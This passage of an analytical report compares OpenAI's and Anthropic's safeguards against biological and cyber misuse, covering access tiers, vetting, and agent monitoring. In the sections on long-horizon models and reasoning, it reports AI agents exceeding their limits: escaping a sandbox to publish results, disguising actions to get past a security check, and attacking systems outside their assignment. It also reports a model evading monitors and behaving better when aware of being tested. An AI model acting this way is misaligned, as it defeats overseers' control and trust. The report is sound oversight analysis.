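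By late 2026 OpenAI had several such programmes. Its biology programmes give access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of life-science research models that it launched in April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Its cybersecurity programmes came with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent released in February. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's 2025 exemptions.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What the company still controls |
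|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions | Organisations it already has a relationship with, after manual vetting | Exemptions from certain classifier actions | It monitors use and can switch the classifiers back on |
| Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | Everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments | Separate safeguards, and stricter monitoring than for Research |
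| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | More advanced models for frontier biology | Separate biological safeguards |
| Rosalind Biodefense and government access | Trusted developers and institutions doing defensive work | GPT-Rosalind for work on vaccines, diagnostics and early warning | Monitoring, and the power to narrow or withdraw access |
| Default cyber access | Anyone logged in | GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities | Monitoring, strikes and expert review |
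| Trusted Access for Cyber | Businesses and individuals who verify their identity | Continued high-risk dual-use help, such as penetration testing | Harmful actions remain forbidden, and offenders can lose access |

Anthropic vetted organisations in 2025, so it could learn little about the individuals behind the 10,000 exemptions later available to one life sciences company, and it relied on the company to know its own staff.

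OpenAI relies on institutions in the same way. When it released ChatGPT agent, it was planning a programme for life scientists, which became GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI first offered it to American enterprise customers, including Amgen and Moderna, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure setting.

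OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page from late 2026, describes how organisations get access to the model. A verified member of the organisation applies and explains the research and intended use. After OpenAI's reviews, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation. Laboratories at American universities can apply through their lead scientist, but that route doesn't include API access. Approved users may use the model only for internal work. They may not share credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders, which avoids the homework-app problem. OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-Rosalind through Amazon's cloud service.

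Institutional vetting should keep out the novice whom the High threshold describes. Someone with a chemistry degree and a grudge has no verified institution to apply through. But vetting lets in trained scientists, whom OpenAI also worries about, so it replaces many unknown users with far fewer who could do more with the answers. That seems a good trade on numbers alone, but it doesn't address the insider who works for a real institution and falsely gives the same purpose that colleagues give truthfully.

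Users of Rosalind's higher tier, Research, get stronger models and lighter monitoring than users of the lower tier, Discovery, because OpenAI has examined their organisations more closely. The lighter monitoring is convenient for scientists with confidential work, but it means OpenAI watches less closely where a mistake in vetting would do the most harm.

Account controls can also fail through ordinary administrative mistakes. People in an approved workspace can use GPT-Rosalind only if an administrator grants access through a role. OpenAI's help page warns that a permission switched off in one role can still come from another, so an employee could have access when the administrator believes it is off. Such a settings error seems plausible, given that Anthropic's contractor traffic went unfiltered for eleven months.

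The biodefence programme involves more dangerous work because defenders need to study real threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists public-health teams, national laboratories, defence scientists, universities, companies and biosecurity non-profits as possible users. It rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research as defined in a US executive order, which is roughly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. A project to develop a countermeasure may have good reasons to do work close to what is prohibited. OpenAI promises monitoring and expert review of the model's scientific output, which is more scrutiny than ChatGPT users' questions receive.

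None of these three documents gives the number of organisations OpenAI has approved, rejected or removed. Those figures would help outsiders check OpenAI's 2025 forecast that trusted access would carry minimal risk.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the opposite default

OpenAI made the same kind of precautionary designation in another field when it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent product, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities.

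OpenAI set passing thresholds on three tests, which covered hacking puzzles, attacks on real web-application flaws, and complete operations against a simulated network. It considered passing all three necessary for High capability but not proof of it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

The improvement was again small. The new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles. OpenAI had not rated the predecessor High because it wasn't consistent enough, and on the web-application test, which measures consistency, the score rose from 87% to 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is about three more successes in 102 attempts. Still, a committee with a written threshold has less room to argue than the one that had to decide whether ChatGPT agent was past the "cusp".

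When OpenAI announced the model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), though the company had written that it lacked definitive evidence of this.

In biology, OpenAI blocks dual-use detail for everyone except vetted institutions. With GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, anyone who logs in gets the advanced cyber abilities, subject to monitoring. Only people who often use the high-risk functions have to verify their identity, through Trusted Access for Cyber, to keep access to them. OpenAI can also send some risky requests to a less capable model, and it can warn users, restrict their access or ban them.

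The difference exists because defenders and attackers do much of the same work, and there are many defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone preparing to break into it. OpenAI also expects other developers, including those who release open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, so it wants defenders to have them first.

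Under this arrangement, whether a user must show identification depends on the account's history. This suits the threat OpenAI has in mind, a long campaign rather than a single break-in. But a patient attacker who rarely uses the risky functions would never be asked for identification, and OpenAI concedes that someone might get useful help by splitting a campaign into steps that each look low-risk.

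An identity check can confirm a user's name, but not whether a penetration tester has permission to attack a particular system, which is usually the only difference between the tester and a criminal hacker. Knowing users' real names makes them easier to punish, which will deter some of them. OpenAI still expects a few bad actors to get through, citing failures by the outside firm that verifies identities, banned users who return under new names, and malicious applicants who pass the vetting. It therefore keeps monitoring verified users, and those who repeatedly ask for help with harmful actions can lose access to the model.

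The number of access tiers has tended to grow. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates Codex model, adds trusted access program for cyber defense* reports that verified experts could already get a version of GPT-5.2-Codex with looser filters. In February OpenAI added an invitation-only tier for security teams that needed a more permissive model. According to Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI*, a post on a personal website, by May there was a third tier with its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests for help taking malicious software apart.

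### One model under two names

Anthropic applied the distinction in June 2026 by releasing one model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable is the public version and has the broad biology filters.

Under the 2025 arrangement, exempt customers used the same product as everyone else, with some of the classifier's actions switched off. With two versions, Anthropic makes much of the decision about trust earlier, when it decides which version a customer can use. Broad filters are easier to keep on the public version because they no longer have to suit every scientist. But this arrangement helps biologists only if they can get the other version, which may be harder for a small laboratory with no existing relationship with Anthropic than for a drug company.

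## Do the safeguards cover what an agent does as well as what it says?

Vetting and bans only help if a company can recognise misuse, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic looked for it mainly in text. OpenAI's monitor sorts biological content into classes, and Anthropic's classifiers score prompts and answers. This works when a user wants information from an agent, because the agent's research report is text. It works less well when the agent fills in forms, runs code or operates another company's service, because a harmful action may leave very little text to classify.

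OpenAI knew about this problem before it launched ChatGPT agent, and listed "agent hijacking and tool misuse" among the weaknesses it expected attackers to try. How well the safeguards work depends on where the harm appears, which could be on the screen while the agent is running, across a long series of steps, on an outside website or inside a customer's own software.

### Text that appears while the agent is working

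ChatGPT agent shows the user a live record of its reasoning and actions, known as its trajectory. The real-time monitor is meant to keep dangerous content out of this display, but OpenAI admits that fragments may appear briefly before the final answer is blocked.

The cause may be timing, since blocking the final answer can't take back what the user has already read in the summaries of the agent's reasoning. OpenAI doesn't list those summaries among the things its monitors scan, although FAR.AI's comments suggest that some monitoring also ran during the reasoning.

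OpenAI has not published a test of how much unsafe material someone could collect by recording the screen over many similar tasks. Its red-teaming offers some indirect reassurance. The 16 specialists used tools such as web browsing in every conversation and could submit whole trajectories as unsafe, so leaked fragments could have counted against the system. But OpenAI's results don't separate those leaks from unsafe final answers. Account reviewers should also notice anyone who keeps repeating blocked tasks.

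Hiding the trajectory would prevent these leaks, but people need it to supervise the agent. A user who sees that the agent is about to email the wrong person can stop it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that ten gave users detailed records of the agent's actions and let them see its reasoning.

OpenAI later found a way to reduce the leaks without hiding everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, first used with GPT-5.6, that detect when harmful content may be coming. The system then pauses the text before it reaches the user while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI uses this only in higher-risk cases and doesn't specify whether the pause also applies to the live display of an agent's actions.

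### Long tasks made of harmless steps

Suppose someone asks an agent when a family will be on holiday, which burglar alarm their house has and where to hire a van. Each question could be innocent, but together they suggest a burglary. A classifier that checks one message at a time will miss this pattern, so detecting it requires a safeguard that covers the requests together, such as offline monitoring or account review.

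An agent may split a task into dozens of routine-looking searches, which makes this kind of misuse harder to spot. But it usually combines the results in a report that the monitor can read, which makes the misuse easier to spot. If a patient user asks for the pieces in separate conversations and assembles them at home, the monitor has no combined report to read.

When OpenAI and Anthropic launched their 2025 models, neither had published a test of a long biological task made of harmless-looking steps. In the closest later study, Wintermute and colleagues hid hazards inside agent tasks, and nearly all the combinations of model and software refused those tasks less often than routine ones.

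SecureBio's tests of Astra were more encouraging. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. But these scores measure whether the model answered each request, not whether the safeguards would detect a dangerous project spread over many harmless ones.

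OpenAI addresses this problem more directly in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, it warns that a hacker could combine steps that are each permitted across sessions, accounts, products and tools, and it assesses the risk of whole operations. In biology, it still relies on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder novices.

Teran described the 2025 design as focusing on patterns of prolonged misuse rather than on blocking every dangerous question. That is true of account review, but the real-time monitors classify individual pieces of content. She thought the protections should be judged by how they performed in practice.

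### Actions on outside websites

If someone asks an agent to order materials for a dangerous project, the model should refuse. If it doesn't, OpenAI's blocked-site list or the supplier's own checks might stop the order. Asking the user to confirm the order won't help if the user wants it to go through.

A text classifier gets little information from an agent's clicks. A click on a button marked "Confirm" looks the same whether the order is for printer paper or something dangerous. To tell the difference, the monitor would need access to the page or a record of the earlier steps. OpenAI limited the agent's terminal to requests that fetch data, so the agent would more likely place an order through the visual browser.

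OpenAI tested some of the agent's actions and compared several results with those of Operator, its earlier browsing agent. The Operator scores in the table are for the version that ran on o3.

| What the test measured | ChatGPT agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a web page | 95% | 89% |
| Resisting attacks that try to make it fetch and leak private data | 67% | 75% |
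| Asking for confirmation before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refusing disallowed financial tasks such as gambling | 97.0% | Not given |
| Refusing high-stakes tasks such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

The first three tests mainly concern protecting the user from hijacking or mistakes. Only the last two measure what happens when the user asks for something forbidden, and both involve money. On account transfers, the new agent did clearly worse than the old one. OpenAI gave no comparable score for purchases or bookings that could contribute to a biological weapon.

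By September 2026 OpenAI was running evaluations that judge the safety of a model's actions as well as its final response. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra acted more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to help plan violent attacks or commit fraud. These evaluations are closer to the kind of test needed, but the examples are not biological either.

Suppliers can apply extra checks to orders from agents only if they can tell that an agent placed them. ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to each web request so that sites can confirm where it came from. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that did this. But according to the index's entry for *ChatGPT Agent*, its requests can also carry a generic label like the Chrome browser's, so a site that doesn't check signatures may mistake the agent for an ordinary visitor. Six of the 30 agents explicitly used such labels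 and connected from residential or local IP addresses.

### The same model inside a customer's own tools

ChatGPT agent's confirmations, blocked sites and Watch mode are features of the product, so a company that builds its own agent on the model through an API doesn't get them. The company still gets the model's refusal training and any classifiers that run on API traffic, but it decides what the agent can access and when a person must approve an action.

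Those classifiers may lack information about what the customer's software will do. Suppose a laboratory connects a model to its equipment, and the model sends the instruction "run program 4". The developer's classifier can process those words, but only the laboratory's software contains the steps of program 4. If the conversation doesn't describe those steps, the classifier can't detect whether they are dangerous.

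Anthropic's 2025 promise to reconsider its safeguards for each "novel product surface" also covers new forms of access that might make the safeguards harder to enforce. Its Responsible Scaling Officer would consider changes in the threat, how consistently the safeguards worked across products, and whether the classifiers covered the right topics. If Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its case, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

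This promise is useful because the same model can be riskier in a new product. OpenAI, for example, put Astra into a set of always-on agents called dots less than four weeks after releasing the model. But Anthropic promised only to "consider" these factors, which doesn't commit it to new red-teaming or to publishing its conclusions. The promise also applies to products that Anthropic launches, so if a customer connects Claude to new laboratory software through an existing API, the wording doesn't clearly require a fresh review.

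Anthropic also promised to keep an inventory of its models on different surfaces and check that the classifiers could still run on each. During the eleven months after it published that promise, the classifiers were missing from its own feedback platforms. This failure makes it harder to trust similar assurances about environments that Anthropic controls less. Its policy requires it to document how models meet the standard in other companies' environments. Anthropic says it has done so but keeps the details confidential.

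Before Astra's release, four private organisations attacked its safeguards through a special testing API. OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for getting past its policies while leaving the model capable. That is a good result, especially since the API showed the testers which layer had blocked them. But the finding concerns jailbreaks, and the customer in the laboratory example might not need one.

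### From single messages to sequences of actions

OpenAI changed its approach to monitoring after its model broke rules during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and published the results.

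In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and carried on. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would have approved the outcome.

OpenAI paused access to the model, used the failures to write new evaluations, and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user decides whether to continue.

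To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed low in severity, but it gave no counts. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access.

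In September OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers using Astra. The monitor checks for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. Its coverage depends on how the customer accesses the model. The table includes Codex (OpenAI's programming agent) and two developer interfaces, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API.

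| Route to Astra | Does OpenAI monitor the agent's actions? | Can it connect them into one trajectory and pause the work? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with stored reasoning or a continuous connection | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes, and it can send alerts | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

OpenAI says in its overview that this monitoring covers all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, which sounds more complete than the coverage in the table. OpenAI leaves out the Chat Completions API because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time through it. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step first, so harmful actions can happen before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges.

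For biological misuse, the bigger limitation is that the monitor is designed to detect an agent disobeying its user. An agent helping a malicious user is following instructions, so the monitor may not flag it. Even if the monitor did pause the work, some products let the user review the explanation and resume. That is sensible when the user is the one at risk, but here it would let the attacker decide whether to continue.

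OpenAI still uses its separate two-stage system to detect misuse. It now lets the monitoring read more context for accounts it considers high-risk in cybersecurity. It also combines warning signs from several conversations, a safeguard it describes in connection with self-harm and violence. OpenAI could presumably apply the same methods to biology, but the card describes no equivalent for biology beyond account review.

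Anthropic's exchange classifier was a step in the same direction, but a question and its answer still provide much less context than a month-long project. Offline monitoring of stored conversations is better suited to finding such a project, but Anthropic had given this monitoring lower priority by February 2026.

Two events in 2026 showed that agents can exceed their instructions. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. Both events involved cyber behaviour in tests, so they are only indirect evidence about customers misusing an agent for biology.

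### When the model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A trajectory monitor gets a lot of its evidence from the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before acting. The same action can look innocent or dangerous depending on the reasoning behind it. When OpenAI released Astra, it acknowledged that this evidence had become less reliable.

OpenAI measured part of the change by telling models to write their reasoning in a particular style, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with more control over its reasoning text may be better able to leave out incriminating parts. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the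 internal monitors detecting them.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. The company found no sign of the model hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a similar comparison, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, against 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising that it is being tested.

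An instruction to evade monitoring is also more realistic when the concern is misuse, because a malicious user might give one. But misuse monitors have an advantage that misalignment monitors may lack, because dangerous information has to appear in an answer, a file or a tool call before it can help a novice. A classifier may catch it there even if the reasoning revealed nothing. Activation classifiers and Anthropic's probes also don't depend on what the model writes.

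The problem could grow as other companies adopt similar designs. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about OpenAI making the technique normal. They feared that others would take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, called for an industry-wide standard to keep chains of thought monitorable.

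### What other agent products disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about their safeguards than most companies that sell agents. Staufer and colleagues searched documents public by the end of 2025 for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents. They found no information for 135 of the 240 resulting entries. The share missing was highest for business agents, at 66%, and lowest for chat-based agents, at 44%.

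Twenty-five of the products had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Nine had no documented guardrails. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues give the number as only two in their case study of ChatGPT agent. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in just one.

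Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent with one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index. Once a user had started a task, Comet carried on without asking for approval. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, uses permissions and user roles to limit what those agents can access, and leaves much of the responsibility for guardrails to the customer.

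A product with an empty entry may still have protection against biological misuse. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and they recorded only safeguards specific to each agent, not those of the underlying model. Nearly all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they may inherit classifiers from the model's developer. Protection applied through the API may therefore be the main biological safeguard for many of these agents.

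The index also omits some published information. Its entry for ChatGPT agent doesn't list the two biology monitors among the guardrails, and it names SecureBio as the outside tester without mentioning FAR.AI or the UK institute. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.
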